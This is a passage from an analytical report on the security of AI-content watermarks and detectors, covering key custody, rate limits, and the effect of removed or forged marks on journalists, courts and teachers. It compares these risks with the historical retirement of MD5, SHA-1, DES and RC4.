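An outage does the least harm. The marks stay in the content, so people can check it when the service returns. In the meantime, OpenAI's own tool can still read OpenAI's marks, and Rijo reports that Google has built checking into its Gemini app and Chrome browser. Whether these tools run on the same servers as the site is not public.

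Wrong answers are worse, because people may act on them. Google acknowledges on the site that, in very rare cases, the detector reports a mark in unmarked content. A bad update could make these errors more common. If Google's million or so daily checks were all on unmarked files, a rise in the false positive rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would increase false alarms from about 1,000 to about 10,000 a day.

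Google can correct the detector for later checks but can't recall the results people already have. The European code partly remedies this by requiring that users be able to download a signed copy of any result, with a hash of the file, the time and the name of the detector. After a faulty update, a newspaper could find its saved results from the affected hours and repeat those checks.

The greatest danger is a break-in that exposes the detector's secret keys. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), a paper on marking computer code, describes a common arrangement in which a service tests each submission against the keys of all registered AI companies. Each key takes about 40 milliseconds, so the service can try two dozen in a second. This is convenient for the person checking, but it puts every company's key in one place.

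In the six-company example, suppose each company keeps its own key and the service holds copies of all six, with the same 2 per cent risk as each company. The expected number of companies affected doubles to 0.24. The chance that all six fail in the same year rises from almost nothing to 2 per cent, the same as with a custodian.

#### Ways to connect separate detectors

The European code commits its signatories to making their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. It names several ways to do this, and how a failure would spread depends on the method.

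- **Forwarding through a standard interface:** A checking program queries the companies' own detectors, so a break-in at the program would expose users' files but not the companies' secrets.
- **A signpost:** The content carries a second, publicly readable mark that names the right detector. If someone damaged or faked the signpost, people might consult the wrong detector and find nothing. The main watermark would still be there for anyone who tried the right one.
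- **A shared detector:** A group of companies runs one detector that other signatories can join. If it holds every member's key or network, it has the weakness of the central service in the example. It avoids this if it only passes files on to the members' own detectors.

Companies may also propose another solution that works comparably well. The code requires whichever solution they choose to include safeguards against misuse and not weaken the other watermarks in the content.

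#### Limits on queries

Each answer from a detector reveals some information, so outsiders who can query it often enough may learn how to defeat the watermark even if the detector's secrets never leak. Gowal and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of queries, which slows such attacks.

OpenAI sets strict rate limits on its checking service and accepts one file per request, with audio no longer than a minute. For SynthID, the service reports whether it detected the mark and sometimes the model and time, but gives no score showing how close the file came to the detection threshold. OpenAI's guide tells developers not to use repeated queries to reverse-engineer, remove or evade a watermark. Google's site also has daily limits.

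When companies share a mark, limits on how many checks a person can run are only as effective as the loosest limit on any detector that reads it. A person can check an OpenAI picture with OpenAI's detector until they reach its limit, then continue with Google's. To close that gap, the companies would need to set their limits together, or at least tell each other about suspicious patterns.

The European code encourages companies to use rate limits against attackers, and it tells them to protect access to a detector if uncontrolled access could weaken the mark. But it also promises regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, schools and civil society organisations free access with no limit on the number of requests. That covers thousands of organisations, many of them small. Companies can't rate-limit these accounts, so they have to rely on checking who the users are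 and watching for unusual behaviour. Security also depends on how well small organisations, such as local newspapers, protect their passwords.

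## What a detector's answer is worth after a break

If attackers can remove the mark, "not detected" becomes weaker evidence, because a marked picture can now get the same result as an unmarked one. Forgery weakens "detected" instead, because a genuine photograph can now test as AI-made. Journalists, platforms, courts and teachers don't rely on both answers equally, so a break that ruins one person's evidence may hardly matter to another.

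### The two answers in numbers

Suppose somebody checks 100,000 pictures, of which 30 per cent come from AI tools that mark their output. The other 70 per cent are photographs, drawings and AI pictures from tools that add no mark. The detector finds 99 per cent of the marks and wrongly reports a mark in 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures. Rijo reports that Google's own tests gave similar rates. The 30 per cent and the shares of removed and forged marks below are invented.

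Before the scheme is broken, the detector reports the mark in 29,700 of the 30,000 marked pictures and in 70 of the 70,000 unmarked ones, so a positive result is right 99.8 per cent of the time. It finds no mark in the other 300 marked pictures and 69,930 unmarked ones, so 0.4 per cent of negative results are wrong.

If people strip the mark from half of the marked pictures, the detector misses those 15,000 as well as 150 of the 15,000 still marked. Of about 85,000 negative results, 18 per cent are then for AI pictures that were originally marked. If people instead forge marks on 5 per cent of the unmarked pictures, the detector flags 3,465 forgeries on top of its usual false positives, and only 89 per cent of positive results are correct.

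| Situation | "Detected" is right | "Not detected" conceals a picture that had a genuine mark |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 99.8% | 0.4% |
| Half of the genuine marks removed | 99.5% | 18% |
| Forged marks on 5% of other pictures | 89% | 0.4% |
| Both | 81% | 19% |

These figures are averages over many pictures. Attackers don't choose pictures at random, so the figures are probably worse for disputed ones.

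### When people can remove the mark

Fact-checkers already give little weight to a negative result. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, calls the presence of a SynthID mark a very strong indicator, but notes that its absence may only mean somebody used a different tool. Google similarly cautions on its public site that "Watermark not detected" means the software found no confident signal, which doesn't entirely rule out AI, as Rijo reports. The picture may come from a tool that doesn't use SynthID, or heavy editing may have removed the mark. OpenAI warns that the same can happen with its pictures.

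Many generators never add the mark. Google's detector can't recognise pictures from xAI's Grok or Meta AI, for example. EBU Spotlight, a guide for newsrooms from the European Broadcasting Union, also notes that OpenAI's checker doesn't accept video. A negative result therefore never proved that a person made the picture, so removing the mark can only do limited damage to the result's value as evidence.

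To see the size of that limit, suppose that 20,000 of the 70,000 other pictures in the illustration came from AI tools that add no mark. Even before a break, about 29 per cent of the pictures with a negative result are AI-made. After people strip half of the genuine marks, the figure rises to about 41 per cent. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the jump from 0.4 to 18 per cent suggests, because anyone who read "not detected" as "a human made this" was already wrong more than a quarter of the time.

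The loss is greatest for a narrower question, whether a picture came from one of the participating companies. Before a break, a negative result is good evidence that it did not. Afterwards, the value of a negative result depends on who had a reason to strip the mark, and people who mean to deceive have the strongest reason. If they strip every mark from the pictures they post, 30 per cent of the negative results in the illustration are for AI pictures, the same share that somebody would have guessed without running the check.

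If a break allows only removal of the mark, positive results keep nearly all their value. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reports that a fake picture of the American senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media in July 2026 until the fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID mark in it. That check would still work after such a break, provided the hoaxer hadn't stripped the mark. Platforms that label marked uploads would still label pictures from people with nothing to hide, but they would miss more of the deceptive ones.

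### When people can forge the mark

Forgery does more damage because it undermines the answer people trust. OpenAI tells users that if its checker finds an OpenAI watermark or signed label, its tools generated the image, and that errors are rare. This is true only while nobody else can produce either one.

A forger would put AI marks on real photographs that matter to somebody, such as evidence of a crime, a politician in compromising company, or a war scene. Suppose a newsroom checks only disputed pictures. If 30 per cent of them carry genuine AI marks, as before, and half of the rest carry forged ones, a positive result is right 46 per cent of the time.

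A forged watermark could start a false rumour, as an error by a different kind of detector did. Hive's tool looks for signs of AI in the picture itself instead of a hidden mark. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, the tool gave a video of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in a café a 96.9 per cent probability of being AI-generated. Social media users then presented the result as proof that he was dead. Comparisons with other pictures of the same café confirmed that the video was genuine. A rumour based on a forged watermark would be harder to dismiss, because people have better reason to believe a watermark than a classifier's estimate.

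Once marks can be forged, people whose AI pictures carry genuine marks can also answer a positive result by claiming that somebody planted the mark. A newsroom can't refute this with the detector, so it needs other evidence, such as the original file, other pictures of the scene or a witness.

Signed labels help with only part of this. A photographer whose camera signed the original file can use that file to show that the forged mark was added later. But a newsroom can't conclude from a missing OpenAI label that an OpenAI mark is forged, because uploads and screenshots often strip genuine labels.

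#### Platforms

Most uploads to a social network are probably not marked AI pictures, so forged marks make its positive results less reliable than a fact-checker's. If only 1 per cent of uploads carry a genuine mark, 91 per cent of positive results are correct before a break. If somebody then forges marks on 1 per cent of the other uploads, that falls to 48 per cent. A fact-checker can look for more evidence before publishing, but a platform that labels or hides posts automatically acts on the result alone.

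Berg (2026), a photojournalist, warned of this outcome in a report to Google about ordinary false positives. Berg reported that the detector had flagged authentic photographs edited with professional software. Automated filters could then suppress genuine news pictures or cut off income from them, and carefully edited professional work would be affected more than unedited snapshots. The evidence for the errors is Berg's own account, but the argument about platforms doesn't depend on it. Forged marks would have the same effect, but an opponent could choose whose pictures to target.

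#### Courts

A court deciding about one picture has other evidence too, so it needs to know how far the detector's result should shift the odds. Before the break, a marked AI picture is 990 times as likely as any other picture to test positive (99 per cent against 0.1 per cent). If the court initially thought the picture was equally likely to be a marked AI picture or not, a positive result would make the odds 990 to 1 that it is one.

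If 5 per cent of the other pictures carry forged marks, about 5 per cent of them test positive, and the ratio falls to roughly 20. Even odds then become 20 to 1. That may be enough in a civil case, where the court often asks only which account is more probable, but a chance of error of about one in twenty is high for a criminal trial.

Even a ratio of 20 is too high if somebody with a stake in the case could have forged the mark. If the court thinks there is an even chance that an opponent would have forged it on a genuine picture, the ratio is only 2, and the detector's result is very weak evidence.

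The same method gives the value of a negative result. Before the break, a negative result cuts the odds that a picture carried a genuine mark to about a hundredth of what they were. After people have stripped half of the marks, it only halves those odds.

#### Teachers and the people they accuse

Text detectors are less reliable even before a break. OpenAI's detector wrongly flags about one unmarked text in a hundred at the setting OpenAI tested. A teacher who ran 150 essays written without AI through such a detector would have a 78 per cent chance of accusing at least one innocent student. Testing each essay for several companies' marks would raise the risk further. Students can already escape detection by thoroughly rewriting an AI essay, so a new way of removing text marks would mainly save dishonest students some work and change little for teachers.

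Forging a mark on text differs from forging one on a photograph because a text mark is in the choice of words, so nobody can add it to a finished essay without changing some of the wording. A student who hands in an essay directly is therefore fairly safe from a forger, unless somebody else edited the text first. The danger is greater when the accuser supplies the copy, for example in an anonymous complaint to a publisher or a prize jury. The writer can defend against this by producing the original, because its wording will differ from the forged copy's.

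Drafts and a document's saved version history show how the text came about, whatever the detector reports. They are especially useful to writers who can't run the companies' text detectors themselves.

People were uneasy about text marks before anyone had broken one. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, describes a fear that Anthropic's mark will brand anyone who uses AI, and argues that it doesn't work that way. The strength of the mark is used to infer whether, or perhaps how much, Claude helped with a passage. Even when the mark is sound, a positive result is poor grounds for punishment, because Claude may only have translated a student's own essay. Literary prizes have met a similar problem with other AI detectors. When several winners of the Commonwealth Foundation's short story prize were suspected of using AI, Indicator, a publication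 about digital deception, called relying on detectors for such arguments "dicey".

After a break, students who did use AI could also claim that the mark was forged. A school that had treated the mark as decisive would have to go back to questioning students, comparing their earlier work and reading their drafts.

### Telling a break from a fault

Users might not notice a break, because detectors also give wrong answers for ordinary reasons. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes a case from January, after the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Its reporters asked Google's Gemini app to check the picture for SynthID, and the app answered that Google's AI had probably generated or altered it. They published a story. When they asked again a few hours later, Gemini called the picture an authentic photograph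 and did not mention SynthID. In a third check, it answered that "this image was not made with Google AI".

Google's staff could not reproduce the first result and never explained it. The reporters had no other way to test the picture, so they couldn't tell whether the first answer was a false positive or the last a false negative. (Gemini's third answer was also firmer than the caution on Google's public site allows. After removal became easy, an answer in those words would mislead people far more often.)

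The Intercept's main conclusion, that the image had been altered, survived because it had better evidence than the detector's answer. A member of the US cabinet had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed, her lawyer was there and didn't see her cry, and the White House didn't dispute the alteration. But the reporters lost their evidence that the tool used to alter the image was Google's.

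Six months later, Schenk identified a fault that could produce contradictions of this kind. When a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the rest. It reported no mark in a marked video if the user had uploaded an unmarked picture first, and it reported a real photograph as AI-made if the photograph followed a marked file. Several of Schenk's colleagues reproduced the error, and Google fixed it by mid-July. The mark still worked, but a user who saw only Gemini's answers might have suspected that someone had removed the mark from the video or forged one on the photograph.

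Google's separate detector site avoids that fault but has had others. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector reported AI in five pictures shared by politicians, although the people who posted them denied using AI. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The update suggests that at least some of the five were false positives, but the denials alone don't prove it, since a politician might not know what an aide's editing software had done.

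Claims of an actual break are just as hard for outsiders to settle. In April 2026, a software developer claimed to be able to remove SynthID from images and add it to others. Google denied that the developer's tool could systematically remove the mark. Weatherbed (2026) covered the dispute for The Verge in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* without testing the tool, and judged that unskilled people did not appear able to defeat SynthID. In late July, Ars Technica published *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026), but the article added that the mark doesn't solve the problem of AI misinformation.

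Google's denial and the press coverage suggest that there was no break up to July 2026. They don't rule one out, because Google has an interest in the answer and journalists can't inspect the system from inside. The developer's unresolved claim already has some effect on disputes, because anyone who faces a positive result can cite it, and a newsroom or school has only Google's word to counter it.

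### Content from before the break

A break also affects pictures and texts published long before it, because the detector examines whatever copy it is given today. If forgery becomes possible in 2027, a forger can add a mark to a photograph from 2010 and circulate the result. If removal becomes possible, people can strip marks from AI pictures that have been online since 2024. Copies that nobody has altered still test as they did before, but the person checking a copy usually doesn't know whether it has been altered.

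An obvious remedy is to trust results for older content and doubt only what appeared after the break. This rarely works, because the dates that come with a file are weak evidence:

- **The file's own date** is ordinary metadata. Anyone can edit it, and a screenshot replaces it.
- **A date read from the watermark** is only as trustworthy as the mark. A forger who can write the payload may be able to write an earlier date.
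- **The date of a web page or post** may establish that a picture appeared there at that time, but not that the copy now under test is identical to it.

Plain text has even less to offer, since people can copy it without bringing any date along.

The date of the break is uncertain too. A researcher who finds a weakness may publish it, but someone who wants to exploit it has reason to keep quiet. Suppose the public learns of a break in September, and investigators later find forged marks from March. Every positive result between those months becomes doubtful, and earlier ones are safe only if the forgery began in March.

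Dates help when somebody independent has kept an exact copy. A picture agency's archive from before the earliest plausible date of the break can show what a photograph looked like and whether it carried a mark. The simplest case is a photograph known to predate August 2023, when Google announced SynthID. If a copy tests positive now, somebody has forged the mark, somebody has since run the picture through an AI tool, or the detector is wrong. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* recommends reverse image search for finding original sources. This is more useful after a break because a forger can't easily alter every older copy on the internet.

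Saved results have a similar value. A signed result with a hash, which the European code requires detectors to offer, shows what the detector found in one exact file on one day. If that day falls safely before the break, later forgery can't change the result. But someone must have saved it. Rijo reports that Google deletes uploads to its site once it has returned the result, so a person who needs the result a year later can't expect to get it from Google.

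Fact-checkers already cite the mark in published verdicts. Full Fact, for example, called a picture of a total solar eclipse over Stonehenge fake and noted that it contained a SynthID watermark. After a forgery break, a test that the fact-checkers made beforehand would still be good evidence. A sceptical reader who repeated the test would learn much less, because someone might have added the mark to the online copy later. In this case the reader could still check astronomical records, which settle whether such an eclipse took place. For a picture of a private meeting or a street arrest, the detector's result may be the only evidence.

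## How shared hash functions and ciphers were retired

A hash function produces the short number, or hash, that ties a signed label to one exact file. A cipher uses a secret key to scramble data so that only someone with the key can read it. Banks, governments and software makers all rely on the same few hash functions and ciphers, and have had to give up several after cryptographers found ways to break them. Four of these, MD5, SHA-1, DES and RC4, stayed in use long after the first published warnings, in some cases for decades after a working attack existed.

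### MD5

Ronald Rivest of MIT designed the hash function MD5 in 1991. People used it mainly for digital signatures, because signing software signs a file's hash instead of the whole file. This is safe only if nobody can find a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash. A signature on one of those files is also valid for the other, so an attacker can get an authority to sign a harmless file and then attach the signature to a harmful one.

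The cryptographer Hans Dobbertin found a collision in one component of MD5 in 1996. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for the whole function. Their colliding files were short strings of meaningless data, so it wasn't obvious that anyone could exploit them, but by 2007 researchers had described a way to do so.

On 30 December 2008, Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues published *MD5 considered harmful today*, which turned the theory into a working attack on website certificates. A browser trusts a site because a certificate authority has signed the site's certificate. The team prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one for an ordinary website and one that made its holder a certificate authority. They bought a signature for the first from a commercial authority and copied it to the second, where it was also valid because the hashes matched. All major browsers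 trusted the resulting rogue authority, which could have signed certificates for fake copies of any site. The team backdated the rogue certificate so that it had already expired and nobody could misuse it.

Most authorities had stopped using MD5 by then, but that did not protect their customers. Browsers trusted every authority on their lists equally, so the few that still used MD5 exposed every website. The C2PA trust list for signed labels has the same weakness. Sotirov and colleagues noted in their slides that authorities were still signing with MD5 four years after the 2004 collisions. The authority they had fooled stopped using MD5 within a day of the demonstration.

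In May 2012 security researchers discovered Flame, a spying program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature, which let Flame pose as a Windows update. They could do this because a Microsoft licensing service for business customers was still issuing certificates signed with MD5. Microsoft revoked the certificates involved on 3 June. Marc Stevens, one of the 2008 team, examined the forged certificate and found that Flame's makers had used an unpublished collision method. The certificate apparently dated from February 2010, more than two years before Flame was discovered.

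The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, advised against MD5 for signatures in March 2011, but MD5 remained in use in less visible places. In July 2024 researchers used MD5 collisions to get past RADIUS, a protocol that many company networks use to check logins.

### SHA-1

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes cryptographic standards for federal agencies, and much of the world follows them. It published SHA-1 in 1995. A SHA-1 hash has 160 bits, so finding a collision by brute force should take about 2⁸⁰ hash computations. In February 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2⁶⁹, some 2,000 times fewer. This was still more than anyone could carry out, but it showed that SHA-1 was weaker than its designers had intended.

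NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures in 2013, with limited exceptions, according to Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022). Browser makers acted later, but their decisions affected far more people. Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for public websites at the start of 2016, and Chrome stopped accepting them in January 2017.

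On 23 February 2017, researchers at Google and CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Producing them took about nine quintillion (2⁶³) hash computations. Browser makers had dealt with the main public danger just before this first practical break, after using nearly all of their 12 years' warning.

In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced the more dangerous kind of collision, in which the attacker chooses how both files begin, for about $75,000 of rented computing. NIST cites their paper, *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, as evidence that attacks on SHA-1 had become increasingly severe. NIST (2022) announced in December that it would end SHA-1's remaining approved uses by 31 December 2030. That is nearly 14 years after the practical break in 2017 and almost 26 years after the first warning in 2005. After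 the end date, NIST will move any validated security module that still offers SHA-1 as an approved algorithm to a historical list. Vumetric counted 2,272 such modules.

### DES and Triple DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977, used 56-bit keys, which allowed only about 72 quadrillion possibilities. That same year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued that a purpose-built machine costing around $20 million could try every key in a day. This attack required no flaw in the cipher and would become more affordable as chips got cheaper.

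In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second and found the key to a test message in 56 hours. Trying every key would have taken about nine days.

By then many banks had equipment with DES built into its chips. They could keep it by using Triple DES, which runs DES three times with different keys and makes searching through all the keys infeasible. NIST made Triple DES the preferred version in 1999 and limited plain DES to older systems. It published a new cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in 2001 and withdrew DES in May 2005, almost seven years after the machine and 28 years after Diffie and Hellman's warning.

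Triple DES, like DES, encrypts data in 64-bit blocks, and after enough blocks under one key its output begins to reveal patterns. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent used this weakness to recover a login cookie, the small file that keeps a user signed in, after capturing about 785 gigabytes of a browser's traffic. Triple DES was a temporary fix, but it lasted more than two decades before NIST stopped allowing it for new encryption after 2023. Agencies may still use it to decrypt old data.

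### RC4

Rivest designed the RC4 cipher in 1987, and his company, RSA Security, kept the design secret until someone posted it anonymously on a mailing list in September 1994. The leak didn't break RC4, because its security depended on each user's key, but it let outsiders study the design, and they soon began to find flaws.

In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a weakness in the RC4 cipher that broke WEP, the first encryption system for Wi-Fi. Other researchers had a working attack within weeks. The Wi-Fi industry's 2003 stopgap still used RC4 so that people could install it on existing equipment as a software update.

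Many websites switched to RC4 after researchers in 2011 demonstrated BEAST, an attack on the way browsers used other ciphers. RC4 was protecting about half of all encrypted web traffic when five cryptographers published an attack on its use in web connections in 2013. The IETF banned it from web connections in February 2015. That July two Belgian researchers recovered an RC4-encrypted login cookie in about 75 hours, and the main browsers dropped the cipher during 2016. Microsoft continued to support it for logins on company networks, and in December 2025 announced a plan to turn it off there by default by mid-2026.

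### Why withdrawal took so long

The table counts from the first serious published warning to the date when a standards body banned the method from its main use.

| Method | First warning | Practical break | Ban on main use | Years from warning to ban | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 1996 | 2004 (collisions), 2008 (certificate) | 2011, signatures | 15 | Microsoft licensing certificates until 2012; network logins in 2024 |
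| SHA-1 | 2005 | 2017 | 2013, US federal signatures | 8 | Other approved uses until the end of 2030 |
| DES | 1977 | 1998 | 2005 | 28 | Triple DES for new encryption until the end of 2023 |
| RC4 | 2001 | 2001 (Wi-Fi), 2015 (web) | 2015, web connections | 14 | Logins on Windows networks |

Old equipment caused much of the delay. A payment terminal or Wi-Fi card may stay in service for a decade, and its owner may be unable to update it. In early 2016, after certificate authorities had stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates, the payment company Worldpay asked for an exception because thousands of its terminals could not use newer ones. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, agreed. Refusing would have stopped shops from taking card payments, while the risk from a few more certificates was small. Many reasonable exceptions like this can keep a weak method in use for years.

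Signatures may also need to be checked decades after they are made. A contract signed with SHA-1 in 2008 may matter in court in 2028, and checking it will require software that can still compute SHA-1. In 2015 NIST therefore told agencies to stop creating SHA-1 signatures but let them continue verifying old ones. Even after 2030, NIST will keep the SHA-1 specification available for handling information protected earlier. Software that still supports an old method often accepts new material made with it too, unless someone configures it to check the date.

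No one had the authority to make everyone switch. The IETF can publish a ban but can't enforce it, and NIST's rules bind only federal agencies and their suppliers. In 2008 each certificate authority decided for itself when to give up MD5, so everyone remained at risk until the last one stopped using it. Progress was faster when a few companies could refuse the old method on behalf of their users. Google announced in September 2014 that Chrome would phase out SHA-1 certificates, which forced site owners to replace them or lose visitors. Google finished the phase-out 28 months later.

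Some of these causes apply to AI watermarks more than others. Companies mostly add the marks on servers that they or their cloud partners control, so old equipment should hardly delay a switch. Google also presumably has far more influence over its few partners than the IETF had over thousands of firms. Material already in circulation is a bigger problem, as it was with old signatures, because detectors have to keep recognising the old marks.

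### Reserves of a different design

The attacks of 2004 and 2005 also worried NIST because its existing replacement for SHA-1, the SHA-2 family, was built on the same general plan as MD5 and SHA-1. An approach that had broken both might eventually break SHA-2 as well.

In 2007 NIST opened a public competition for a new kind of hash function. It chose a design called Keccak in October 2012 and published it as SHA-3 in August 2015. The older functions read a file block by block, update a running result and release that result as the hash. SHA-3 keeps a much larger internal state, of 1,600 bits, and releases only part of it. Cryptanalysts tried to break the candidates throughout the competition, so NIST had evidence of their security before it chose.

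SHA-2 has held up so far, so nobody has needed SHA-3 as an emergency replacement. NIST recommends either family to anyone leaving SHA-1. But a backup has to be ready before an emergency, because designing and testing a new hash function takes years.

NIST followed the same policy when it prepared for quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods behind most signatures and secure connections on the internet. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers. In August 2024 NIST published ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which is used for signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of finding particular points in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions.

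In March 2025 NIST chose HQC, which is based on error-correcting codes instead of lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC is larger and slower, so NIST kept ML-KEM as the main method. It expected to finish the HQC standard in 2027. NIST already had a backup for signatures, SLH-DSA, which depends only on hash functions.

Choosing a different design soon looked wise. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Anthropic had shared them two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. The most important result is a quantum algorithm that attacks structured lattices, whose repeating pattern makes ML-KEM and ML-DSA fast and compact.

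CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the algorithm does not currently threaten the standards. It needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than older attacks, which were already far beyond practical reach. Its significance lies in what happens as the problem grows. If NIST responded to a future attack by scaling its standards up in a certain way, their strength against a quantum computer would rise much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports an estimate by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that the new algorithms need at least billions of error-corrected qubits, the working units of a quantum computer, while today's machines have thousands of qubits.

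CIRG still thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon, but doesn't know whether they will make the actual standards easier to break. It advises organisations to continue the transition, because a much smaller quantum computer would be enough to break today's RSA and elliptic curves. It also wants NIST to standardise more methods with varied designs, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

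A reserve helps only if software can switch to it quickly, so CIRG recommends designing systems so that engineers can replace one method without rebuilding the rest. Another approach is to use two methods together. Chrome and other browsers already combine the elliptic-curve method X25519 with ML-KEM to agree on keys, so someone who records a connection has to break both to read it.

### The schedule for RSA and elliptic curves

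*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft from November 2024 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), proposed deprecating the weaker versions of RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallowing all of them after 2035. The final report, published on 27 October 2026, sets NIST's current timetable. It is stricter than the draft because it deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). It still disallows them after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026).

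An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 sets earlier deadlines for the government's most important systems. Agencies have to move those systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and everything else by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems |
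| 15 March 2027 | Chrome plans to stop trusting certificate authorities that use the P-256 elliptic curve |
| 2030 | US agencies move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange; NIST deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after this year |
| 2031 | US agencies move the same systems to post-quantum signatures |
| 2035 | US agencies finish the move; NIST disallows RSA and elliptic curves after this year |

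The 2027 dates result from a warning on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They said these did not present an "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up their transition at once.

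Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers, and the companies say they don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had planned to spend several more years on their own migration. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

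Neither the agencies nor the companies named an algorithm, so outsiders have had to guess. The NSA's guidance tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than the two largest standard ones, and accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. From this, one cryptographer inferred that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The security firm Bitsight read the same list as an inventory checklist, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography*. Matishak and Martin note that none of the algorithms on the removal list was approved for national security systems anyway, which favours Bitsight's reading, although the companies' haste supports the cryptographer's inference.

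Google's reaction was the most concrete. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) announced on 3 December that Chrome will show a full-page warning from 15 March 2027 to visitors to any site whose certificate depends on a P-256 authority. Site owners have 102 days to get a new certificate, compared with the 28 months Chrome allowed for SHA-1. On the same day, NIST (2026) urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition and asked cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections in light of what AI can now do. The 2030 and 2035 dates now look like the latest limits for the transition.

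The change affects signed provenance labels. C2PA's specification lets companies sign with RSA or with elliptic curves, including P-256. Anyone who could forge these signatures could attach a convincing label in a trusted company's name to any file. Issuers will have to adopt new signature methods and certificates, and the software that checks labels will have to recognise them. Hidden watermarks don't depend on RSA or elliptic curves, so these discoveries are no reason to doubt them.

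### How far watermarks resemble these cases

There is usually measurable warning before a published hash function or cipher fails. When Wang's team reduced the work needed to find a SHA-1 collision from 2⁸⁰ to 2⁶⁹ computations, anyone could estimate how long the remaining margin would last as computers improved. The failure of DES was even more predictable, because its timing depended on the price of chips. Watermarks have no comparable measure, since tests of everyday editing don't measure how much work an attack would take.

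Secrecy makes the problem worse for image marks. Thousands of researchers could examine SHA-1, and users learned something from each partial result they published. Few people can examine private networks this way. Google and its partners can, but they may be reluctant to announce a weakness before they have a replacement. An outsider who finds a weakness can exploit it quietly, and the first public sign may be a run of wrong answers from the detector.

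Text marks are closer to a cipher, because researchers can look for faults in a published method such as SynthID-Text while the companies' keys stay private. But these methods are new. Dathathri and colleagues described SynthID-Text only in 2024, and SHA-1 had been public for ten years before anyone found a serious weakness in it.

Open and private methods differ less than they used to. The makers of Flame used their own unpublished collision method for about two years before anyone noticed, even though MD5 was public. In December 2026 two companies knew of weaknesses in widely used cryptography, while the public had only a general warning. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, calling such a warning "quite rare". SHA-1 declined openly over years, so its users could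 see what they needed to replace. That may become unusual if AI systems continue to find weaknesses this quickly.

The comparison with AI provenance is weakest for old content. Suppose a museum signed a photograph in 2010 using SHA-1. The collisions of 2017 don't let anyone make a different picture that matches the signature, because a collision attack produces two new files together. Matching an existing file is far harder, and nobody has a practical way to do it even for MD5. The museum can also preserve the evidence by signing a new SHA-2 or SHA-3 hash of the photograph while the old signature is still sound.

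A company can't do this for its watermarked pictures, because it doesn't hold the copies that people have posted and saved. Once the watermark is easy to remove, an old picture that has been stripped of it can be traced only if its maker kept a fingerprint of the picture or a signed label survives.

Breaking a cipher can also expose data encrypted in the past. According to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and nobody can re-encrypt a copy that an adversary holds. The damage is limited to data that somebody recorded in transit. With watermarks, no recording is needed because the marked pictures are already public.

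## When one secret was built into many companies' products

SHA-1 contains no secret, so each company could stop using it when ready. In other industries, products from hundreds of companies contained secrets from one source, so nobody could fix a leak alone. The best-known cases are the film copy-protection systems CSS, HDCP and AACS, and a set of test keys that computer makers shipped by mistake. In all four cases, secrets reached the internet while the products were still on sale.

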